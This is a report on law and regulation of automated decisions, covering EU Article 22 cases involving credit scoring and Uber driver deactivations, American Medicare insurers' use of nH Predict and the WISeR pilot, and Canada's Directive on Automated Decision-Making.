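The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that an explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The company therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. It does not have to disclose the algorithm, and a formula would not be enough because most customers could not follow it. The CJEU suggested that a company could tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

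For example, a credit agency might tell Elena that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she has actually lived there for five years, she knows which record to correct. But this would not tell her whether length of residence is a fair reason to refuse a loan. A company that uses 30 factors could also mention the most harmless-looking one and leave out others that mattered more. A regulator would need to check how the company chose its examples as well as whether they are accurate.

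MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) explains that a company claiming a trade secret must submit the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, but the CJEU held that national law may not decide the balance in advance for every case.

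In the SyRI case, by contrast, the Dutch state did not show its risk model even to the judges. The CJEU's procedure at least lets an independent judge or regulator examine a secret model. But the customer may still be unable to comment on evidence she has not seen, so she depends on the judge or regulator having enough technical help to notice any flaws in the model.

### Amsterdam's test of human involvement

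Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and drivers from Britain and other countries have sued it there. Drivers needed the company's app to get passengers, so when Uber closed an account, the driver lost that income at once.

Uber's fraud software applied dozens of rules to data about drivers. It might flag possible fraud, for example, if a driver repeatedly cancelled rides within a short time. Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that a specialised team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree to close an account. In March 2021 the court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

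The court was stricter with Ola, a similar app, and ordered it to explain a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported that in April the court also ordered Uber to reinstate a separate group of drivers within a week. Uber had not defended that case, so the judgment is weak evidence of how a court would rule after hearing both sides.

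On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of three of four drivers who had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber's messages to these three had not described what they had done wrong. Uber could not show how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. The court concluded that the Kraków risk team's work was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so Uber had violated Article 22.

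The fourth driver lost. Uber had given details of the alleged conduct and held a personal interview before closing the account. The court found this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

Both courts heard about a staff review, but the appeal court wanted evidence that it had affected the outcome. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the judges could not identify any case in which the risk team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. It was reasonable to expect Uber to provide this evidence, because the company held the records and the drivers could not know what had happened in Kraków.

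A company could meet the test by recording what its reviewers read, whether they heard the driver and how often they cleared someone the software had flagged. Such records would show that the reviewers had real influence, but not that they were accurate. An interview does not guarantee a fair decision either, since an employee can listen to the driver and then approve whatever the software recommends.

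The appeal court also ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors it had considered and roughly how much weight each had carried. Uber objected that fraudsters could use this information to avoid detection and that competitors could exploit it. The judges accepted that a company may withhold some details to protect trade secrets, but found it disproportionate to withhold everything.

Uber still did not explain the automated part of its decisions. It gave more information only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to comply in two drivers' cases, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU. Uber owed the two drivers €584,000 in penalties, rising by €4,000 a day until it complied.

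### The French complaint and the €825 million fine

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed a separate complaint in France on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers in 2020 and added to it in 2021, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads the investigation, so CNIL passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* dates the start of the Dutch investigation to April 2021.

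The complaint covered several issues, and the Dutch authority dealt with them one at a time. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for not informing drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States. It issued its decision on automated suspensions on 17 August 2026.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings and reports 171 French complainants. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed drivers' accounts if their ratings stayed low. Uber also failed to tell drivers enough about these decisions. Reuters reports that the software looked for drivers who took unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not intend to complete.

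Under a ban on automated suspensions, a driver who is cheating passengers can continue until a Uber employee reviews the case. But an automated suspension can also leave an honest driver who took a detour around a closed road without income until somebody corrects the mistake. The regulator treated even temporary suspensions as significant decisions, so a company cannot avoid Article 22 by calling a suspension provisional. It could keep an employee on duty to check alerts, or ask national legislators to authorise short emergency suspensions with a right to a quick hearing.

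Companies can learn less from the fine than from the 2023 judgment about how much human involvement is enough. The appeal court had to decide whether Uber's staff had carried out a real review. The regulator found no human intervention in the decisions it examined, which would make the suspensions solely automated under any reading of the law.

### Uber's reply and appeal

Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not close those accounts permanently without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings, which contradicts the regulator's finding. The company said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Uber also said it had abandoned the practices years earlier (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m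 over automated driver dismissals*).

The fine would come to about €6.5 million per person if divided among 126 people. But Uber's count covers only one year and one reason for deactivation. It leaves out the drivers Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud, and the regulator has not published a total for them.

The GDPR also ties the maximum fine to a company's size, not to the number of victims. The limit is 4% of annual worldwide turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the regulator could have imposed almost €1.8 billion, but it chose 1.85% of turnover. A company of that size might treat a much smaller fine as a normal business expense, although a judge could still reduce Uber's fine because few drivers were permanently deactivated.

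Uber's dispute over the facts may matter more. If its employees did review the permanent deactivations, the most serious finding could no longer rest on a complete lack of human involvement. The judges would have to consider, as the Amsterdam appeal court did, whether the review was more than symbolic. This would not affect the finding on temporary suspensions.

The courts had not reached a final decision by October 2026, and the appeal could take years. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced until then had been annulled in court or were still being challenged.

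### Fewer rights when a human signs

The court in the Amsterdam case found that Uber's decision about the fourth driver was made by humans, so Article 22 did not cover it. The court had held that the right to information about an automated system's logic applies only to decisions covered by Article 22, so it also found no sufficient ground to order Uber to explain the software to that driver.

Metikoš criticises this reading. The GDPR requires the information "at least" for Article 22 decisions, which could mean that people are sometimes entitled to it in other cases. In 2020 Austria's data protection authority ordered a company to explain a system that did not decide fully automatically. The Dutch judges based their narrower view partly on the English and French versions of the text. That view also gives companies a clearer rule, which matters because software now contributes to many decisions.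 But it leaves people without an explanation when an official or manager gave a score decisive weight.

The SCHUFA ruling reduces this gap. SCHUFA's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender's employee relies heavily on it, even though the employee formally refuses the loan. But the CJEU considered only a score that one company supplied to another, and did not decide whether the same applies when a company calculates a score for its own staff. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

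The gap gives companies a reason to add a human to the process. This is useful if a company hires staff who speak to drivers and can restore their accounts, but harmful if it pays someone to approve 300 cases a day and then argues that Article 22 no longer applies.

The Dutch authority is preparing guidance on the difference. A draft it opened to consultation in March 2025 would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software, and to use that authority when a case calls for it. In April 2026 it consulted on a second draft, about explanations, which distinguishes describing a system in general from explaining one person's result. An article in the National Law Review advises companies that a reviewer needs both the power to depart from the output and enough information to assess it, and that routine approval is unlikely to be enough.

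Meeting these standards takes more than a signature, but they mainly concern a reviewer's powers and working conditions, not the evidence of accuracy that Green would require.

### Britain's 2025 Act and the EU's proposal

Britain kept Article 22 in its own law when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards.

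| | EU, Article 22 | Britain since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Prohibited unless one of three exceptions applies | Generally allowed with safeguards |
| Decisions based on sensitive data | Allowed only with explicit consent or for substantial public interest | Still restricted, under similar conditions |
| Meaning of "solely" | Left to courts and regulators | No meaningful human involvement; ministers may specify by regulation what counts |
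| After the decision | Human intervention, a chance to respond and to contest the result | The same, with a duty to inform the person about the decision |

The British Act also requires anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This could help claimants like the three Uber drivers, because a decision that closely follows a fraud score is more likely to count as solely automated.

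If Uber had suspended a driver in Manchester under these rules, it would not have had to rely on an exception for contracts or consent. It would have had to tell him about the decision, hear his side and let him ask for a human to intervene. The regulator's complaint about poor information could therefore arise in Britain too, but its main finding, that nobody reviewed the case before the suspension, would not be enough to show a breach.

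Under the British approach, humans review only the decisions that people dispute, so a company can give everyone else an answer immediately. But people have to know about their right to dispute a decision and use it, and a driver may lose several weeks' income before anyone reads his objection, much as Bauserman lost his tax refund in Michigan despite a timely protest. The British safeguards will work for suspended workers only if companies review their cases within days.

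ADCU, which supported the drivers in Amsterdam, objected to an earlier British bill with similar changes. Its general secretary, James Farrar, accused the government in 2023 of dismantling the few protections that workers had against automated decisions. That bill lapsed before the 2024 election, but Parliament adopted much the same approach a year later.

The EU may also loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions for lawful automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would settle the dispute over the word "necessary" in favour of companies such as Elena's bank, though people could still ask for human intervention afterwards. According to PPC Land's report on the Uber fine, the change was still a proposal in August 2026,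 and the case would have looked different under the new text. Uber might have argued that the suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers, but it would still have had to inform them properly.

### Dates and losses

Article 22 was in force for almost the whole period the Dutch authority examined. The fine came eight years after the first suspensions it covered, about six years after the French drivers complained and four years after the period ended. OQ waited more than five years after her complaint for the CJEU's ruling, and the case then returned to a German court. Lawmakers had acted in time in both cases, and most of the delay came from the authorities and courts that had to apply the rule.

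Some of that delay was hard to avoid. Article 22 leaves important terms undefined, and the CJEU first interpreted it more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. The French complaint also raised several issues, and national authorities had to agree on each decision. But the Dutch authority dealt with the suspensions last, although they had cost drivers their income. It fined Uber for them two years after it had ruled on data transfers.

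Nobody has published an estimate of what drivers lost. If the fine survives the appeal, the money will go to the Dutch state rather than to the drivers. The €584,000 that Uber owed two drivers by October 2023 was a penalty for refusing to explain its decisions and did not depend on their lost income. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action against Uber.

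## American health insurers and algorithmic denials of care

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but some American companies decide claims within a public programme and must follow the rules of the agency that runs it. The largest such programme is Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, while in Medicare Advantage it pays a private insurer a monthly sum for each member and the insurer pays for their care. More than half of people on Medicare are now in these private plans.

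An insurer that spends less on care keeps more of the monthly sum it receives. It can limit spending through prior authorisation, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that 99% of Medicare Advantage members need approval for some services, whereas traditional Medicare requires it for only a few. Insurers say these checks prevent unnecessary treatment. Much of the dispute concerns skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. A stay cost traditional Medicare an average of $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

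### How nH Predict could shorten a stay

UnitedHealth Group, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, uses its subsidiary naviHealth to manage nursing stays. In July 2019 naviHealth began using a program called nH Predict for UnitedHealth's members. The program estimates how long a patient's stay will last by comparing the patient with similar earlier patients.

UnitedHealth Group described its procedure in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physiotherapists, use nH Predict's estimate to prepare for a patient's return home and to choose when to review whether the patient still qualifies for nursing care. A coordinator may approve more days but may not refuse them, and refers doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors. The company says these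 doctors decide from the patient's own records and do not rely on nH Predict.

Even under this procedure, the estimate can affect when care ends. Suppose the program predicts 20 days for a man with a broken hip, and his coordinator schedules a review for day 18. If it had predicted 30 days, the coordinator might have waited until day 28. An early review does no harm if the reviewer judges his condition independently, but it adds another chance of a mistaken refusal.

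The estimate would have more influence if coordinators were under pressure to follow it. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against insurers' practices, cites internal naviHealth documents that set a target for 2023. Under that target, staff had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length or risk discipline. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, a coordinator could allow one patient an extra week only by shortening other stays.

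### The class action against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023, his estate and other plan members or their families sued the company, seeking to represent everyone it denied coverage because of the nH Predict algorithm.

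The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the claimants' allegations that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from it. They also allege that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, so the company must have known that the tool was inaccurate. According to the newsletter, the claimants allege in their complaint that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. They also allege that whenever a patient won, the company soon issued a new refusal, and that it paid the few claims that neared the end of the appeals process to keep them out of court.

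UnitedHealth told The Minnesota Star Tribune that the allegations were unfounded and that only medical directors make coverage decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). No court has yet decided who is right.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from the four-stage appeal that Medicare claimants must normally complete before they sue, which none of them had done. He relied on another part of *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which lets courts waive this requirement. He reasoned that a patient who goes without care during an appeal may suffer harm that a later payment cannot repair, and that the alleged cycle of repeated refusals would make an appeal pointless.

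The second obstacle was the Medicare Act, which overrides state law on matters that federal Medicare standards cover. Tunheim therefore dismissed five of the seven claims, including one that the company had refused care in bad faith. The two remaining claims concern the insurance contract. UnitedHealth told members in its documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions, so the court can ask whether the company kept that promise without ruling on what Medicare should cover.

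The surviving claims therefore mainly concern who made the decisions. UnitedHealth could win by showing that its doctors really made them, even if they often decided badly. Another insurer might avoid a similar lawsuit by removing the promise from its documents.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evidence including analyses of nH Predict, records going back to 2017, and the pay and performance reviews of the staff involved, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The judge cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth introduced naviHealth's staff and software together, so the increase alone can't establish whether the staff or the software caused it.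 The pay and performance records could show whether staff were penalized for departing from nH Predict's predictions.

The claimants seek damages on the basis that members overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence that courts may not second-guess prices a regulator has accepted. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had given the claimants until the end of December to ask for class action status and required both sides to be ready for trial in December 2027. The September hearing reopened that timetable, so a trial may come later.

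### Federal and state rules on who decides

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, tightened its rules while nH Predict was in use. *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023), which has applied to coverage since January 2024, bars private Medicare plans from using stricter criteria than traditional Medicare. The plans must also base each decision on the patient's own circumstances, including her medical history and her doctors' recommendations and clinical notes.

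CMS explained in February 2024 how this applies to software. WHCA's *CMS Releases FAQs Clarifying 2024 Medicare Advantage Final Rule* quotes an example that closely resembles nH Predict. An insurer may use a program to predict the length of a stay, but may not end a patient's care based on that prediction alone. Someone must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care. AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans* adds that an insurer breaks the rule if its algorithm relies on a larger data set instead of the patient's own records.

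The guidance still allows the prediction to influence the person who reassesses the patient. It also does little to help patients sue. Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken claims because federal standards cover how insurers must make coverage decisions. A patient can rely on the rule in her own appeal, but only CMS is well placed to stop an insurer from breaking it routinely.

Some states have passed their own laws. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or change care as not medically necessary. An insurer may use AI in its reviews, but the tool must take account of the patient's individual circumstances and may not replace the clinician's decision. The law covers private health insurance regulated by the state. On Tunheim's reasoning, federal law would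 probably prevent patients from using it against a Medicare Advantage plan.

### How long a clinician spends on a refusal

A law like California's protects patients only if the clinician examines the case. A lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. No doctor could read a medical record that quickly. Cigna is contesting the case. In October, the claimants asked a California court to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

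UnitedHealth's figure of 122 medical directors means little without the number of cases they decide. If each handled 40 cases in an eight-hour day, they would have 12 minutes per case. That may be enough for a simple case, but a doctor could spend those 12 minutes finding reasons to agree with the referral. A regulator should also ask how often medical directors approve care that the coordinators doubted.

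### The arithmetic of rare appeals

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review refused 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those.

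At these rates, 10,000 requests lead to 1,200 refusals. Patients appeal 216 of them and win about 205 of those appeals. They never appeal the other 984. The number of wrongful refusals that stand depends on how many of those 984 were wrong, and nobody has reviewed them. The table assumes that all 205 reversed refusals were wrong and that the few insurers upheld were right.

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrongful refusals that stand | As a share of all wrongful refusals |
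|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 13% | 128 | 38% |
| 50% | 492 | 71% |
| 95% | 935 | 82% |

Appeals therefore miss most wrongful refusals if more than about 21% of the unappealed ones were wrong. The last row applies the appellants' success rate to everyone, which is not justified. As with Australia's home care reviews, people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some appeals succeed because the doctor supplies a document missing from the original request, a point that insurers stress. KFF suggests that insurers may also prefer to give in because upheld refusals go to an independent reviewer, and a loss there damages the plan's public quality rating. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal, or may not know that they can.

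The 13% in the table comes from an earlier study by the inspector general, as described by APTA (2022), an association of physical therapists. Experts re-examined a sample of refusals and found that 13% of those issued through prior authorisation were wrong. The study covered many kinds of care, so the share for nursing stays could be higher or lower. Re-examining a sample is more reliable than counting successful appeals because it includes refusals that nobody challenged.

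The June 2024 figures do not measure the accuracy of nH Predict either. NaviHealth handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. But UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023. If so, people refused those requests without the tool, and banning it would not have prevented the refusals. The figures also concern admission to a facility, whereas Lokken lost his cover during his stay.

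The pattern extends beyond nursing care. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests of all kinds. Patients appealed 11.5% of those refusals and at least partly won 80.7% of the appeals. About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. Patients won 67% of appeals in 2025 data from the largest insurers, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

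### AI-assisted approval in traditional Medicare

In January 2026 CMS extended prior authorisation to more services in traditional Medicare through a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a private company uses AI to help review requests for treatments such as spinal injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for severe wounds.

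CMS had good reason to examine some of these services. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. The pilot excludes emergencies and treatments where delay could put a patient at substantial risk. A licensed clinician must support every recommendation not to pay. A doctor may treat a patient without prior approval, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

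The companies receive a share of the savings from the claims they refuse, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). If that share were 10%, refusing one average skin substitute claim would earn a company $2,120. CMS says it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. The penalty for high appeal rates may be weak, because patients in traditional Medicare appealed against only 6.4% of prior authorisation refusals in 2022. To enforce the penalty for inappropriate decisions properly, CMS would have to examine refusals that nobody had appealed.

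The prior authorization pilot reduced spinal injections by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% in its first six months, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may have stopped requesting treatments, and a patient cannot appeal if her doctor never made a request.

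Some patients have struggled to get care they had received for years. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, said in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* that he spent ten hours on the road to get one of his regular spinal injections. In Texas, companies and officials estimated that reviewers approved only 62% of requests on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. CMS ordered Virtix Health, the company reviewing requests in Washington state, to correct its slow decisions. Records described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* show that CMS questioned at least four of the six companies within three months. Critics also doubt that busy clinicians will resist automation bias.

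Congress may still end the pilot. According to Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to lawmakers before launching it. Members of both houses have introduced resolutions to repeal the program.

### Dates and losses

UnitedHealth began using nH Predict for its members four and a half years before the rule on individual circumstances took effect. Insurers already had to pay for medically necessary care then, so the rule made an existing duty more specific. The first court ruling in the Lokken case came 13 months after the rule took effect and decided only which legal claims could continue. The Government Accountability Office scrutinized WISeR sooner, issuing its finding about four months after the launch.

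The families named in the Lokken case paid about $220,000 for care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Nobody has published a total for other members or shown how many would have lost coverage without nH Predict. Winning an appeal does not undo all the harm. KFF reports that an initial refusal delayed post-hospital care by an average of five to six days, and patients often pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

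According to Healthcare Dive, the inspector general told insurers and CMS that refusal rates alone cannot show which decisions were wrong. CMS expects to require figures for each type of service from 2027, but KFF thinks researchers won't be able to use them for several years.

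## Laws written before the harm in Canada, the European Union and Colorado

CMS tightened its Medicare rules only after insurers had begun using software such as nH Predict. Canada, the European Union and Colorado tried to set rules before deployment. Canada's rules have applied to new federal systems since April 2020. The EU has postponed the main duties in its law until December 2027, and Colorado repealed its first law before it took effect.

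### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets management rules for the federal government, launched the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019. The directive binds departments but is not an Act of Parliament. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement in decisions affecting people's rights or interests, such as permits and benefits. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having an officer sign the decision, whereas a company can sometimes avoid Article 22 of the GDPR that way.

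A department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it launches a system. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. They cover the data, the algorithm, the kind of decision and its likely effects. A system that scores up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

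Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. A department that earns at least 80% of these points deducts 15% from its risk score. For example, a department planning software to recommend who gets a disability benefit might score 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum. This puts the system in Level III, where a human must make each final decision. If the department also earns 62 safeguard points, its risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II, where it may refuse people without any human involvement.

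The safeguards may make errors rarer, but a wrongful refusal does just as much harm to the person who receives it. Another weakness is that, under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it means that ignorance lowers the score. Departments also score themselves, although they must repeat the assessment before launch and publish the result.

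The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 version, sets these duties for each level:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effects | Brief and reversible | Short-term, likely reversible | Ongoing, hard to reverse | Irreversible |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
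| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Human role | None required | None required | Set points for human intervention; a human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval | None | None | The department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

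The duty to explain also grows with the level. For the least serious decisions, a department publishes a general explanation of common results. For more serious ones, it must explain to each person it refuses how it reached that person's result. At every level, it must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, test for bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

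Some of these duties are easier to meet than they appear. The expert who reviews a system may be a contractor, or the department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead. The 2023 text also requires a human to make the final decision in Levels III and IV, as Australia's home care delegates formally do, but it doesn't expressly require that the person be free to reject the software's result. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed closing this gap by requiring that humans check each result for accuracy and be able to override it.

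### Exemptions and amendments

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover provinces, cities, the armed forces, national security systems, or systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly changed. Departments can also request exceptions.

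The most important exemption may be the Canada Revenue Agency, which falls outside the directive because of its founding law. The agency pays child benefits as well as collecting taxes, so a scandal like the Dutch childcare one could begin in an agency that does not have to follow the directive.

The directive also exempts software that only performs calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age. Departments therefore do not have to assess simple tools, but it is hard to decide which tools are exempt. An official could have described Robodebt's averaging as a calculation, although it replaced a judgement about when someone had earned their money. The directive, properly read, would cover such a system.

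The Treasury Board has amended the directive three times. The 2023 amendments extended it to decisions about the government's own employees and strengthened the rules on explanations and bias testing. They also required departments to publish peer review findings before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the June 2025 amendments as improving transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials.

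During the review that led to the 2025 amendments, officials proposed that departments record complaints and human overrides and use them to find faults. This would have given departments the feedback that many reviewers lack. The officials also proposed dropping the duty to release source code, because the government no longer required this for its other software.

### Evidence on compliance

Departments were slow to publish their assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited an early newspaper report of a single submission, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later reported 18. These numbers don't give a compliance rate, because they don't include the number of systems that needed an assessment.

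The Treasury Board did not seem confident that departments were complying either. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to increase and verify compliance, and proposed that a senior official confirm in writing, before each launch, that the system met the rules. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* reports that departments had until 24 June 2026 to make systems from before June 2025 comply with the amended directive.

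A department that breaks the directive's rules may face measures under Canada's law on public finances. But the directive provides no compensation for a person refused a benefit by a system that nobody had assessed. She would have to challenge the decision through the ordinary routes.

In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of its AI systems, which could make missing assessments easier to find. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. It found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Many of these, such as legal research tools, probably do not need an assessment.

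Das and colleagues found that the entries described what the software could do but rarely how staff learned to use it, what it got wrong or how much discretion officers kept. For example, one tool highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' requests to hire foreign workers, but the register does not describe what an officer does if the tool leaves out an important detail. The researchers studied only the entries, so some departments may have good procedures that their entries leave out.

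### Immigration refusals prepared with Chinook

Canadian immigration officers use a program called Chinook, which condenses an applicant's information, according to HR Insider's *Is a Decision-Maker's Use of AI Unfair?*. Several people whose applications were refused have argued in Canadian courts that the program made the process unfair or restricted the officer's discretion.

In *Haghshenas* (2023), a work permit applicant argued that AI had produced the refusal. According to BC Injury Law, Justice Brown of the Federal Court accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but found that a visa officer had made the decision. Brown therefore considered the use of AI irrelevant to the court's task of deciding whether the decision was fair and reasonable. Lawyers disagree about whether Chinook is AI, but that question matters less than what the officer saw and read.

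Other judges have held that using Chinook is not a problem in itself. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes a challenge that failed because the applicant had only speculated about how the program worked. Courts can reasonably ask for evidence, because an officer who reads a summary and then the full file has done nothing wrong.

But the immigration department does not keep some of the records that Chinook produces, so an applicant may be unable to get that evidence. In *Ocran* (2022), the court left open whether the missing spreadsheets made the official record inadequate, according to the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*. The applicants in *Mehrara* (2024) argued that a judge could not review a decision properly without seeing what the officer had seen. The ruling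 entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the software, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

The applicants in *Mehrara* still won, because Justice Battista found the officer's reasons inadequate and set the decision aside. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that officers must fully consider an application whatever tools they use, and that a decision based on a truncated view of it may be unreasonable.

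A judge can apply this test without understanding the software. If a student submits a detailed study plan and the refusal ignores it, the judge can see the gap in the reasons. The test works less well if the reasons sound plausible but Chinook has left out a document that should have changed the officer's decision. It also does not show whether the same omission has affected thousands of other applicants.

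The Treasury Board takes a different view of the officer's role from Brown's. Under its guide, a summary that helps an officer determine eligibility counts as partial automation, so a department must assess any such tool that it developed or significantly changed after April 2020. A published assessment could give applicants some of the evidence they have struggled to get in court.

### What the EU AI Act asks of those who build and use a system

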